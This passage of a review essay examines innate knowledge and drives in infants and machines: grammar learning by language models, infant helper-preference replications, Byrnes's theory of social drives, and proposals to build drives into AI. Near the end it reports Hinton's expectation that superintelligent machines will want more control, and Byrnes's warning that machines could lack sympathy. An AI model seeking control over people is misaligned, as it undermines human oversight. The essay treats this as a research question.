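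Current methods therefore can't learn anything like a toddler's vocabulary from a toddler's recordings. This gives some support to step 4, but the failure of two methods falls far short of proving that every general-purpose learner would fail. Lin and colleagues suggest that models need to use people's gaze and pointing, and to keep track of things that somebody mentioned a moment ago or is about to fetch. A learner might acquire some of these abilities on its own, as Ullman's program did with gaze.

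### Grammar and the dispute over linguistic bias

The argument for built-in structure is strongest for grammar, where linguists can point to rules that children learn from almost no examples. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, English speakers move "will" to the front. A child might instead have learned to move the first auxiliary verb, which here is "did". Most questions children hear fit both rules. By one estimate, sentences that distinguish them make up less than 0.1% of speech to children.

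Yang and colleagues trained language models on up to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, near the high end of estimates for what a child hears by age five. They removed sentences that would give direct evidence for the rules they were testing. They then gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the models assigned the grammatical one a higher probability.

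The table compares a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with a simple statistical model that predicts each word from the four before it. The last column gives figures for older children from earlier experiments, which used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

| Rule | Transformer | Four-word model | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming questions | 53.8% | 56.9% | 80% (up to age 5;11) |
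| Who "herself" can refer to | 65.1% | 43.1% | 89% (age 6) |
| Where a question word can come from | 72.2% | 61.4% | 78–93% (ages 4–5) |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 84.9% | 74.6% | – |

Yang and colleagues conclude that networks can learn such rules from indirect evidence, though less efficiently than children. This is fair for the second and third rows but hard to accept for questions, the textbook case, where the transformer did no better than a model that can't represent sentence structure at all. Even with 100 million words and no sentences removed, the transformer scored only 51.9%.

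Linguists and computer scientists argued over what language models imply in a 2026 exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply to 25 commentaries on their earlier article. They say that language models are not evidence against innate biases. They argue that the models undermine the idea that those biases must be specific to language and must completely rule out other grammars. A softer preference might be enough, and it might be useful for many things besides language. One example they give is *information locality*, roughly the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together.

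Several critics objected that language models can learn "impossible" languages, which have rules that no human language uses, such as counting word positions. If so, the models may be too unlike humans to tell us anything about human learning. Futrell and Mahowald answer that in the main study of this question, which Mahowald co-wrote, every impossible version of English was harder for the models to learn than English. They also cite an experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. The second point damages the objection more, because it suggests that humans would fail the critics' test too.

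Two other critics, Rawski and Heinz, pointed out that every learner has hard limits on what it can represent. Futrell and Mahowald agree but think this is trivial. In large networks, these limits matter much less than biases toward some of the things the network can represent. Bayesian psychologists would describe such a network as having a prior that gives very few hypotheses zero probability.

Futrell and Mahowald are right about models trained on far more language than any child hears. For the amount a child does hear, the matter is still open, because the results for questions are compatible with an innate bias specific to grammar but don't show that one exists.

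### From infants' machinery to machines' needs

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers should take innateness more seriously. He wrote cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no innate representations or knowledge and almost no innate algorithms. Marcus argued from biology that neither humans nor successful machines are anything like this.

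His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Go by playing against itself. Its designers had supplied the rules, the layout of the board, and a way to exploit the equivalence of rotated positions, although DeepMind described the program as starting from a blank slate. The designers had also built in tree search, which works through possible moves and replies, and convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere on the board.

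Marcus listed ten things that a more general AI might need from the start:

- representations of objects
- structured, algebra-like representations
- operations over variables
- a distinction between a kind of thing and a particular example of it
- the capacity to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals
- a way to represent what objects can be used for
- contiguity in space and time
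- causality
- translational invariance, or recognising a thing wherever it appears
- the capacity to weigh costs and benefits

The list combines Marcus's own earlier work with Spelke's. In a 2017 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that none of the ten items had to be innate. Marcus pointed out that LeCun's best-known work was on convolution, which builds in translational invariance.

Later work supported only part of Marcus's argument from AlphaGo Zero. He expected that a system for both board games and Atari video games would need more built-in machinery than DeepMind had used for either. In 2020 DeepMind published MuZero, which handled both and had to learn how each game worked instead of starting with its rules. DeepMind had removed much of the built-in knowledge about particular games but kept the general machinery of tree search and convolution.

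A bigger problem is that even if infants have all ten items at birth, a machine might get the same abilities in another way. To conclude that it can't, we would need evidence that no general learner could acquire them from any data engineers could supply. Marcus doesn't claim this, and calls what machines require "an open empirical question".

Luo, Li and Deng (2025) make this separation explicitly in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*. They think that language models lack core knowledge and that this makes them unreliable. For example, GPT-4o was nearly as good as people at understanding intentions but very poor at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can do at about three. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models. Their remedy doesn't require innate structure. They propose training models on huge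 numbers of simulated scenes based on developmental psychology experiments. Like V-JEPA 2 with its animated balls and boxes, such a model would need no built-in object concept, but it would still depend on designers who have one.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet used core knowledge to design ARC, a set of puzzles in which a person or program has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. He wanted to compare humans and machines fairly, so the puzzles assume only basic knowledge of objects, goals, numbers and geometry, taken largely from Spelke's list. A solver needs these priors, whether built in or learned. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a language model with no dedicated system for objects, scored 87.5% on the first version of ARC. Its training had included some of the public ARC puzzles.

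There are still good reasons to build in something that a machine could learn. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which might not survive learning about falling by trial and error. Berke and Jara-Ettinger suggest that firm beliefs about objects also help a learner discover faults in its own perception. Someone who sees water on a hot road recede and then vanish can work out that her eyes are misleading her, because she is sure that real things don't behave like that. This would be harder for a learner that revised its beliefs about objects after every strange sight.

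Many researchers now hold positions between Marcus's and LeCun's. Buckner argues in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that deep learning's achievements support a moderate empiricism, which has more resources than the version critics usually attack. The Zero-shot World Model would fit this view because it combines built-in machinery with learned concepts.

### Built-in knowledge against computing power

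In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. He argued that as the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, general methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge. He thought that because the world is endlessly complex, researchers should stop building in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and build in only methods that can discover this complexity.

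Sutton's argument assumes that computation is what limits performance. He says that if the available computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve. Data can be a limit too. A child hears tens of millions of words by school age, and cheaper computers will not raise that number. A machine with the same input can train on it more times or use a larger network, but at some point it has to rely on its biases.

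Yang and colleagues tested whether built-in biases help when data are scarce. They trained small transformers on 10 million words, with three kinds of help. They first trained one group on strings of nested brackets, which are structured somewhat like clauses inside clauses. In another, they used a parser's analysis of each sentence to guide which words the network attended to.

The third group began with a preference for recent words that faded during training, in imitation of a child's growing working memory. At training pass t, the network lowered the attention score of a word d places back by:

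0.6ᵗ × d

On the first pass (t = 1), a word ten places back lost 6 points. By the tenth, it lost only about 0.06.

On broad tests of grammar, the parser-guided networks did best, followed by those with the fading preference. Built-in structure can therefore help when data are scarce, as we would expect from Sutton's reasoning. But the gains were smaller and less consistent on the rules that linguists cite in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The parser mostly helped with questions and with words like "herself", while brackets combined with the fading preference helped with where question words can come from. The parser also brought in knowledge from outside the 10 million words, which makes its advantage less impressive.

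The Bitter Lesson applies less clearly to structure that a search has found. For example, a search, rather than a person, chose the starting weights that gave McCoy and Griffiths' network its prior for language. Sutton could welcome this, because he wants methods to search for good approximations themselves. Marcus could count the same weights as innate. He describes evolution as a way of building machinery that already contains prior knowledge, and rejects the idea that it is just another form of learning.

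Sutton and Marcus can both be right, because Sutton's advice is about how the structure should be found and Marcus's claim is about what a learner has when it starts. A network whose starting weights came from a long automatic search has a strong prior even though no engineer wrote it. So although the Bitter Lesson is a good argument against writing an object system by hand, it is a poor argument for starting each new learner with nothing.

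### What fits in a genome

If evolution did the searching for humans, the results had to fit in the genome, except for what the environment reliably supplies. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes two bits, for a total of about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 10¹⁴ synapses. Recording one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

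*Lost in translation* uses these figures to argue that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone. That is reasonable if it refers to the details of the wiring. Elman and his co-authors went further, taking the genome's small size as evidence against innate representations. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from the same limit, which he calls the *genomic bottleneck*, but argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome. On his account, the genome must hold a compressed description of the wiring.

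If each synapse stores one bit, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has 2 to the power of 10¹⁴ possible wirings. Genomes of 6 × 10⁹ bits can specify at most 2 to the power of 6 × 10⁹ of them, which is a tiny fraction. Almost all possible wirings, however, are random, with no pattern to compress. The count doesn't settle whether a short description can produce a brain that treats hidden objects as persisting.

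Convolution shows how short such a description can be. Suppose a layer has a million units, each connected to a patch of nine points in an image. That makes nine million connections, but if every unit uses the same nine strengths, nine numbers and a rule for repeating them specify the whole layer. One genetic instruction can similarly apply to millions of cells of the same type, though the brain doesn't copy connections this exactly.

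Compact genetic instructions can produce complicated skills in animals. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the example of spiders, which can build webs soon after birth. They use artificial networks to study how a comparatively simple genome could produce a circuit that works with minimal learning. A genome could also save space by specifying a starting point and leaving the rest to experience. For example, Ullman's rule for finding hands can be stated in four steps, and retinal waves might train a visual system before birth without the genome listing what the system learns.

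The arithmetic is evidence against a genome that stores many detailed, unrelated facts, but not against the few abstract principles about objects that Spelke proposes, and still less against a learning rule that reliably leads to them. Nobody knows how short a description of an infant's object system could be, or whether the same amount of genetic information could also specify what a child will come to value.

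## Infant moral preferences and the innate drives behind human values

Knowing how objects behave helps a child predict what will happen, but it doesn't make her want anything. Psychologists have looked for the beginnings of human values in infants, as they did for object permanence, but with less success. It is also hard to see how such values could be innate, since people care about fairness, honesty and the welfare of their friends, and a newborn presumably has none of these concepts. Anything innate would have to become attached to concepts the child learns later.

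### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) tested whether infants judge others by how they treat somebody else. Infants watched a character called the Climber try and fail to get up a steep hill. In some events a Helper bumped the Climber up the hill, and in others a Hinderer bumped it down. The infants could then reach for either the Helper or the Hinderer, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the Helper.

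Other psychologists suggested that infants simply liked whichever character appeared when the Climber bounced. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this explanation against a social one by varying where the Climber looked. Infants preferred the Helper only when the Climber gazed towards the top of the hill, as if it wanted to get there, which bouncing alone would not explain.

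Replications raised a more serious problem. In a related experiment from 2011, a puppet struggled to open a box, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that had helped it. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed to reproduce this result in two attempts with different experimenters. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the 2007 study using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the Helper, the number expected by chance.

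By far the largest test is ManyBabies 4, a preregistered study. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) report in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, of whom 567 provided usable data. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the Helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

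The reported percentages imply that the social condition included at least 300 infants. The true rate of choosing the Helper in this experiment is therefore unlikely to be much above 55%, which rules out anything like the 26 out of 28 in the original study. A small preference could still exist. The loss of 44% of the sample is a weakness, but it would hide a strong preference only if most of the infants who dropped out favoured the Helper. Inexperience with the method cannot explain the result either, because Hamlin was a co-author of the project.

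Lucca and colleagues mention that the preference may develop later than psychologists had thought. Schlingloff's results with 15-month-olds do not support this, although 32 infants are too few to rule out a moderate preference. The null result also applies only to the hill scenario and to reaching as the response.

### Evidence from the ball scenario

Infants may be more likely to prefer a helper when the story is about a ball. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 24 infants at home over video calls. A toy bear dropped its ball and held out its arms for it. One rabbit always rolled the ball back, and another always ran off with it. After four events with each rabbit, both appeared on the screen for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked, "Who do you like?" Infants looked at the helpful rabbit for 10.1 seconds on average and at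 the other for 6.6 seconds, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helpful one.

This result from a preregistered experiment is clear, but interpreting it as a preference requires assuming that infants look longer at the rabbit they like. In the drawbridge experiment, longer looking was supposed to mean that an event was unexpected. Woo and colleagues assume that looking and reaching reflect the same evaluation, and ManyBabies 4 measured only reaching. An infant might look longer at the helpful rabbit for some other reason, for example because returning a ball is more interesting to watch.

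The preference was also fragile when a rabbit behaved inconsistently, as real people usually do. In a second experiment, with 48 infants, one rabbit behaved the same way five times while the other changed its behaviour on the last occasion. Infants looked somewhat longer at the rabbit that had helped more (12.0 seconds against 9.6), but the difference was not significant when Woo and colleagues analysed the share of looking each rabbit received. The infants gave no sign of noticing the change. In a third experiment, where the inconsistent act came first, they showed no reliable preference.

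Woo and colleagues also cite experiments in which infants preferred those who comforted, protected or shared fairly, and say that meta-analyses still find a robust overall preference for such characters. The main meta-analysis they rely on dates from 2018, before ManyBabies 4. Combining many small studies also exaggerates an effect if laboratories tend not to publish null results. The fairest conclusion is that infants may evaluate others in some settings by the end of the first year, but that the hill experiment is not a sound basis for a theory.

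### Innate morality and learned norms

The review *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* draws a much stronger conclusion from early work of this kind. It argues that humans have an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and constrains how later experience can influence moral development. This form of *moral nativism* credits infants with innate ways of evaluating people, not just a capacity to learn them.

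The evidence falls short of this even if the helper preference is real. An eleven-month-old has always depended on people who fetch things for her, so she could have learned to like helpers. Experiments with chicks could rule out earlier learning about objects, but nobody can raise a human infant without help. A preference for helpers is also not necessarily a moral judgment. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom introduced their study by pointing out that every social animal needs to tell friend from foe. An infant could choose a useful companion without thinking that the Hinderer had done anything wrong.

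A weaker form of nativism holds that people are born with machinery for learning norms but get the norms themselves from their society. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes this proposed system as a set of mechanisms for learning the local rules, following them and punishing people who break them. On this view, the architecture and some of the drives are innate, but the moral concepts are learned.

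Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes even that. She argues that the inherited mechanisms are general-purpose, and that children acquire the parts specific to norms from their culture. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that there is a single mechanism, since existing theories invoke mechanisms ranging from reinforcement learning to specialised adaptations. All these views are compatible with norms differing between societies, so those differences don't help us choose between them.

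One of the simplest accounts is that approval and disapproval work as reward and punishment. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes that they have passed on patterns of behaviour in this way since early in human history. But this only works if approval feels good. Children might learn to value it because it comes with food and comfort, or they might have an innate drive to seek it. An innate drive is hard to explain, because the brain would need to recognise approval before the child has learned what it is.

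### Why genes can't point to a learned concept

In 2022, researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, turned this difficulty into a general argument. Suppose engineers want to build a machine that values trees. During training, the machine will learn the concept of a tree and store it somewhere among millions of connections. Nobody can predict which connections those will be, so nobody can write a program in advance that reads them and rewards the machine for thinking about healthy trees.

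The human genome is in a similar position. Consider the fear of death:

1. A child learns what death is, and some never form the concept until they are several years old.
2. The neurons that come to represent it differ from one person to the next.
3. Genes were fixed before any of this learning happened, so they can't specify a circuit that connects those particular neurons to fear.
4. If people fear death, it must therefore be for some less direct reason.

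The same reasoning applies to a wish for power, loyalty to family, or anger at being cheated, but not to things the senses can detect directly. The nerve cells of the retina are in a predictable place, so genes could specify a circuit that responds to the rough pattern of a baby's face and produces a reward.

The second step is the weakest. A genetically specified circuit could detect concepts if they developed in roughly the same place in everybody, as some visual areas do. But people who are blind from birth still care about others, even though their brains are organised quite differently, so either they manage without that circuit or it never existed.

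The argument ends in a three-way choice. At least one of these must be true:

- The problem can be solved, and evolution solved it.
- Evolution solved it by some means that engineers cannot copy.
- Genes cannot refer directly to most of the concepts that people care about.

The argument supports the third option. If that option is correct, people come to care about each other through fairly simple drives and a lot of learning, which would be encouraging for engineers. The first option would also be useful to them, since they could look for the method and copy it.

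### Simple proxies and the objection from heredity

One reply defends the first option by pointing to imprinting. A crude innate detector for something large, nearby and moving is enough to direct a chick's learning without an innate concept of its mother, because in normal conditions that thing is nearly always the mother. The detector relies on a *proxy*, a simple signal that usually accompanies the thing that matters.

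Proxies fail in unusual conditions. Chicks may imprint on a person, and people get angry with inanimate objects. These mistakes are good evidence that the innate drives behind them rely on crude cues.

Defenders of the original argument answer that imprinting isn't a counterexample, because the detector responds to what the chick sees and doesn't search the brain for a concept the chick has already learned. They are right, and the disagreement is partly about whether an indirect route counts as a solution. It is harder to identify a proxy for something like being cheated, which looks different every time.

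A second reply begins with the circuits that controlled hunger, mating and flight in animals long before the cortex evolved. The cortex learns to predict many things, including the bodily signals these circuits produce, so a learned concept such as an armed stranger becomes connected to fear through ordinary learning, without any gene having to specify where in the brain the concept is. This is plausible for danger, but love of family or a sense of justice would need a much longer explanation.

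Critics with a background in behaviour genetics reject the whole argument. They point out that values are *heritable*, meaning that some of the differences in people's values within a population go with differences in their genes. The heritability of psychological traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood, but it should fall if genes supplied only a few crude rewards at birth and people learned everything else from experience. The critics add that genes that happen to build a better heart spread by natural selection without any process that examines the finished heart, and that genes that build better values could spread in the same way.

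The point about selection doesn't answer the argument, which is about what circuits genes can build. Selection can favour only those circuits. A heart's parts grow in predictable places, so genes can build it without having to locate anything learned.

The heritability of values is also compatible with simple drives. Genes that make one child enjoy company more than another child does will affect which friends she makes, what she reads and eventually what she believes. It may take her years to find the way of life that suits her, so the genetic influence could well grow with age. Heritability figures therefore give no reason to think genes specify values directly, though they are a reason to reject any theory in which everyone starts with the same drives.

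### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, has the most detailed proposal for how innate drives could connect to learned concepts. In *Two subsystems*, part of his series on brain-like artificial general intelligence (revised in 2026), he divides the brain in two. The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in detail.

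The steering subsystem produces some behaviour by itself. For example, a mouse doesn't have to learn to run when a dark shape, usually a bird, expands overhead. The subsystem also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. On this view, humans and squirrels can have rather similar learning machinery and still want different things, because their innate drives reward different things.

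The cortex and the brainstem both process what the animal sees. The cortex can learn to recognise almost anything, but genes can't connect a reflex to a pattern the cortex hasn't learned yet, so the brainstem has its own cruder visual system in the superior colliculus. Spelke suspects that core knowledge resides there too.

*Social drives 1* (2025) distinguishes an innate drive from a *desire*, which is a learned concept that has come to seem good because it was active just before a reward. Someone who wants world peace, for example, has learned the concept, and innate drives have made the thought of it rewarding. A desire tends to fade once it stops predicting reward, so a drive has to keep supporting it.

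### From fear of spiders to sympathy

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) combines the four ingredients of Byrnes's account of social drives into a solution to the problem of learned concepts. The ingredients are easiest to follow through the example of a spider.

The first ingredient is a crude innate detector in the brainstem that responds to small, skittering shapes and makes the heart race. It misses spiders that sit still and also reacts to centipedes.

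The second is a *short-term predictor*, a learning circuit that tries to anticipate the brainstem's reaction from whatever the cortex currently represents. In its simplest form, such a circuit could work like this:

y = w · c

change in w = η × (s − y) × c

Here c is the pattern of activity in the cortex, y the predicted reaction, s the actual reaction, w the strengths of the connections and η the learning rate. After enough encounters with spiders, the concept of a spider produces a high y. The prediction can then set off the reaction by itself, which is why someone's heart races when a friend tells her there is a spider behind her. The genes did not have to specify where in the cortex the concept was, because the predictor found it by learning.

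The third ingredient is control over attention. If a woman is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears, the predictor might learn to connect the singer with fear. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem forces her attention onto the spider and allows learning only while she attends to what she sees, so η in the equation is zero the rest of the time.

The fourth step moves from spiders to people. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means, roughly, "thinking of another person", which briefly turns attention away from the sensations of one's own body. The parts of the cortex that represent feelings then represent whatever fits the person in view. Suppose a woman is looking at Zoe, who seems tense. A predictor that learned to recognize tension from the woman's own body now responds to Zoe's. Because the "another person" signal is on, the steering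 subsystem can treat the result as information about Zoe.

Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation and stresses that it lasts a fraction of a second. It may involve only an association between Zoe and stress. The simulation covers only feelings. The steering subsystem can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, because it has no concept of saxophones, but it does have signals for pain and pleasure.

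A further circuit turns this information into motivation. Simplified, it amounts to:

reward = a × f × p

Here p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, f runs from negative for an enemy to positive for a friend, and a is how much seems to be at stake. If a friend is in pain, p is negative and f is positive, so the reward is negative and relieving the pain becomes attractive. If an enemy is in pain, both are negative, so the reward is positive and the result is spite.

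The same circuit could also make people want approval. It responds strongly to eye contact, and somebody who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person she is looking at. A person would therefore often get the reward when others feel pleased while thinking about her in particular. *Social drives 1* separates four kinds of reward on this basis:

| The other person is | Not thinking about her | Thinking about her |
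|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy: she wants the friend to be happy | Approval: she wants the friend to like and admire her |
| An enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

The theory that norms spread through social reinforcement is incomplete without a drive for approval. If the people around a child admire honesty, being honest brings her approval, so the drive can lead her to be honest without any innate concept of honesty.

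Punishing others for dishonesty is harder to explain, as a reader of *Social drives 2* objected. Byrnes replied that people first get angry when someone else makes their lives worse, and that everybody learns from this that anger at an act is a sign of disliking it. On this account, a child can then win the approval of someone who values honesty by getting angry at a liar. Byrnes admitted that he had not worked out in detail how the circuit would reclassify a friend as an enemy.

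The account also suggests why an infant without moral concepts might prefer a helper. Byrnes thinks that someone who often appears alongside good things may come to count as a friend. If an infant feels a little pleasure when the bear gets its ball back, it could come to like the rabbit that returned it. But this explanation is a guess, and the theory behind it is also partly speculative.

### How much of this is conjecture

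In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls the two-subsystem picture, the innate detectors, and the predictors "rock-solid" in his own mind. He is fairly confident about attention and empathetic simulation, but considers the specific social circuits much more speculative and "oversimplified at best".

Nobody has found the central components. Byrnes guesses that the signal for thinking of another person comes from one of the small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, but says he has no particular insight into which one. As far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the neurons that would mark someone as friend or enemy. Even the parts he considers secure go beyond settled neuroscience. Showing that the cortex learns a great deal does not show that it starts with no useful content. He does accept that its large-scale architecture is innate.

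Animal experiments support the formula only loosely. Rats will free a trapped rat only if they are on friendly terms with it, as the formula would predict. But Byrnes himself points out that a simpler drive might explain this, such as one that rewards a rat for hearing another rat's happy squeak.

The theory's main achievement is to show that the problem is solvable in principle. A learned predictor lets a crude innate signal become linked to a concept that no gene could have located, so values could have an innate basis without innate moral concepts. Byrnes suggests testing the theory by finding the brainstem's face detector and checking, one by one, the groups of neurons it connects to. A complete map of a brain's wiring would make this easier.

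### Proposals to build drives into machines

If human kindness depends on innate drives, a machine could be highly intelligent without being kind. Byrnes cites intelligent sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social drives but still understand the world well. He expects brain-like machines to need a drive such as curiosity to learn at all, but they would lack sympathy and guilt unless researchers worked out how these operate and persuaded developers to include them. By default, developers would install whatever drives suited their purposes, such as increasing a company's bank balance.

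In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that AI should have "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He expects machines to become more intelligent than people and to want more control. He could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying. He has since repeated the idea, including on Canadian radio in February 2026, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).

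Hinton's analogy doesn't specify a mechanism that would give a machine a mother's motive to care. A human mother's care is directed at her own child, partly by hormones and by the child's face and cries. Hinton's proposal leaves open what signal would do this in a machine, and how the machine would extend its care from one person to billions whose interests conflict. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* objects that some mothers don't love their children, and that the proposal assumes a maternal instinct exists. Hinton himself had mentioned that social pressure also makes mothers care for their children, but such pressure might have little effect on a machine more powerful than everyone around it. Good mothers also constantly overrule their babies, and adults might not want a machine to treat them that way.

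Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded that Hinton was offering a simplified version of LeCun's own approach, *objective-driven AI*. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* quotes his proposal that engineers design the system so that it can act only to complete objectives people give it, within built-in limits. The two most important limits would be submission to humans and empathy. He would also include many simple rules, such as the one in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* that a robot should not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compared these limits to the instincts and drives of animals.

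This is more specific about where the drives would go, but some of his examples are much harder to build than others. The knife rule needs detectors for people and knives, which engineers can train. Submission and empathy depend on learned concepts, such as what a person wants and whether she is suffering, so they raise the same problem as the fear of death. Unlike evolution, engineers can examine and adjust a network after it has learned, but they would still need to know what to look for. Byrnes lists a drive to do what a human supervisor wants as one possibility for a machine, but says nobody knows how to build one.

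Copying the human drives exactly might not be safe either. In a discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes said he was not suggesting that a machine with a drive for approval was definitely a good plan. Sympathy has side effects too. A person who feels bad when others suffer can feel better by looking away instead of helping. Sympathy also gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks the drive for approval usually stops them, so a machine with only sympathy might lack that restraint.

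## What a learner must assume to infer human goals and values

A machine with a drive to do what people want would still have to find out what they want. A learner can't observe wants directly, so it has to infer them from what people do and say, and very different wants can produce the same behaviour. Infants begin to solve this problem in their first year, and their mistakes and successes give some idea of what they assume.

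### Infants as readers of goals

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published experiments in which infants repeatedly watched an actor reach for one of two toys. After the infants had habituated, she swapped the toys' positions. The actor then reached either along a new path to the same toy or along the old path, which now led to the other toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the other toy. They seem to have treated the toy, rather than the movement, as the goal of the reach. They did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy. Six-month-olds also showed the pattern with a human hand, and five-month-olds showed it more weakly. In later experiments, three-month-olds looked equally long at both events.

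Infants might learn about goals by pursuing their own, though three-month-olds can't yet pick things up. *Shifting goals* cites evidence that infants' own actions inform how they read other people's. But *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo et al., 2023) reports that infants can infer the goal of a reach without first-hand experience of reaching. Experience may therefore help without being necessary.

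Infants also expect agents to take sensible routes. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed 12-month-olds an animated circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. When the barrier was gone, infants looked longer if the circle made the same, now unnecessary jump than if it went straight across, even though the jump was the familiar movement.

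An infant could expect this without thinking that the circle has a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) contrasts two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire. On this view, one-year-olds give explanations of the first kind, and children later build the second kind on them.

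### How much an agent wants something

The effort people are willing to make for something is evidence of how much they want it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants use this evidence. Infants watched an animated agent and two target characters. To reach the first target, the agent jumped a low barrier but turned back at a medium one. To reach the second, it jumped a medium barrier but turned back at a high one. The agent then stood between the two targets on level ground and went to one of them.

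The agent had approached and refused each target equally often, and every jump took the same time, so infants could not simply count approaches or compare durations. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps. Average looking times were:

| Source of the cost | Infants | Agent picks the target it had paid less for | Agent picks the target it had paid more for |
|---|---|---|---|
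| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

Each result is only moderately strong, and the tests for ramps and gaps were one-tailed. But Liu and colleagues fixed their sample sizes and analyses in advance, and all three experiments had the same result. The experiment with gaps matters most, because an infant who had merely learned that agents climb higher for better things would have had no reason to react to the gaps.

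Liu and colleagues suggest that infants treat agents as maximising a *utility*, U = R − C, where R is the reward of reaching a goal and C is the cost of the action. To get from an action back to a goal, an observer can use *inverse planning*, which is Bayes' rule with a model of planning inside it:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

The planning model supplies P(action | goal), the probability that someone with that goal would act in that way.

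Suppose the low, medium and high barriers cost 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. An observer thinks that reaching a target is worth either 1.5 or 2.5 to the agent, with equal probability. A simple planning model is:

P(jump) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R − C)))

Here β is how reliably the agent does what pays. With β = 4, the observer gets these probabilities for the agent's behaviour towards the second target:

| What the agent did | If the target is worth 1.5 | If the target is worth 2.5 |
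|---|---|---|
| Jumped the medium barrier | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Refused the high barrier | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.78 |

The probability that the second target is worth 2.5 rises from 50% to 0.78/(0.78 + 0.12), or about 87%. The same calculation for the first target gives about 13%. The observer then runs the planning model forwards and predicts that on level ground the agent will choose the second target about 85% of the time. An infant with these expectations should be surprised if the agent chooses the first target.

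Liu and colleagues compared a full model of this kind with simpler ones that used only costs, only rewards, or particular visual cues. Only the full model fitted all their results and several earlier ones. That doesn't show that infants calculate anything like the table. It also doesn't show where the ability comes from, since ten-month-olds have had ten months of watching people act.

### Infants and machines on the same test

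The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark* tests infants and neural networks on the same animated scenes of simple shapes moving around a grid. For *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (2023), Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues collected 288 responses from 58 eleven-month-olds across the benchmark's six tasks. In each task, infants watched an agent behave consistently eight times and then saw two different endings.

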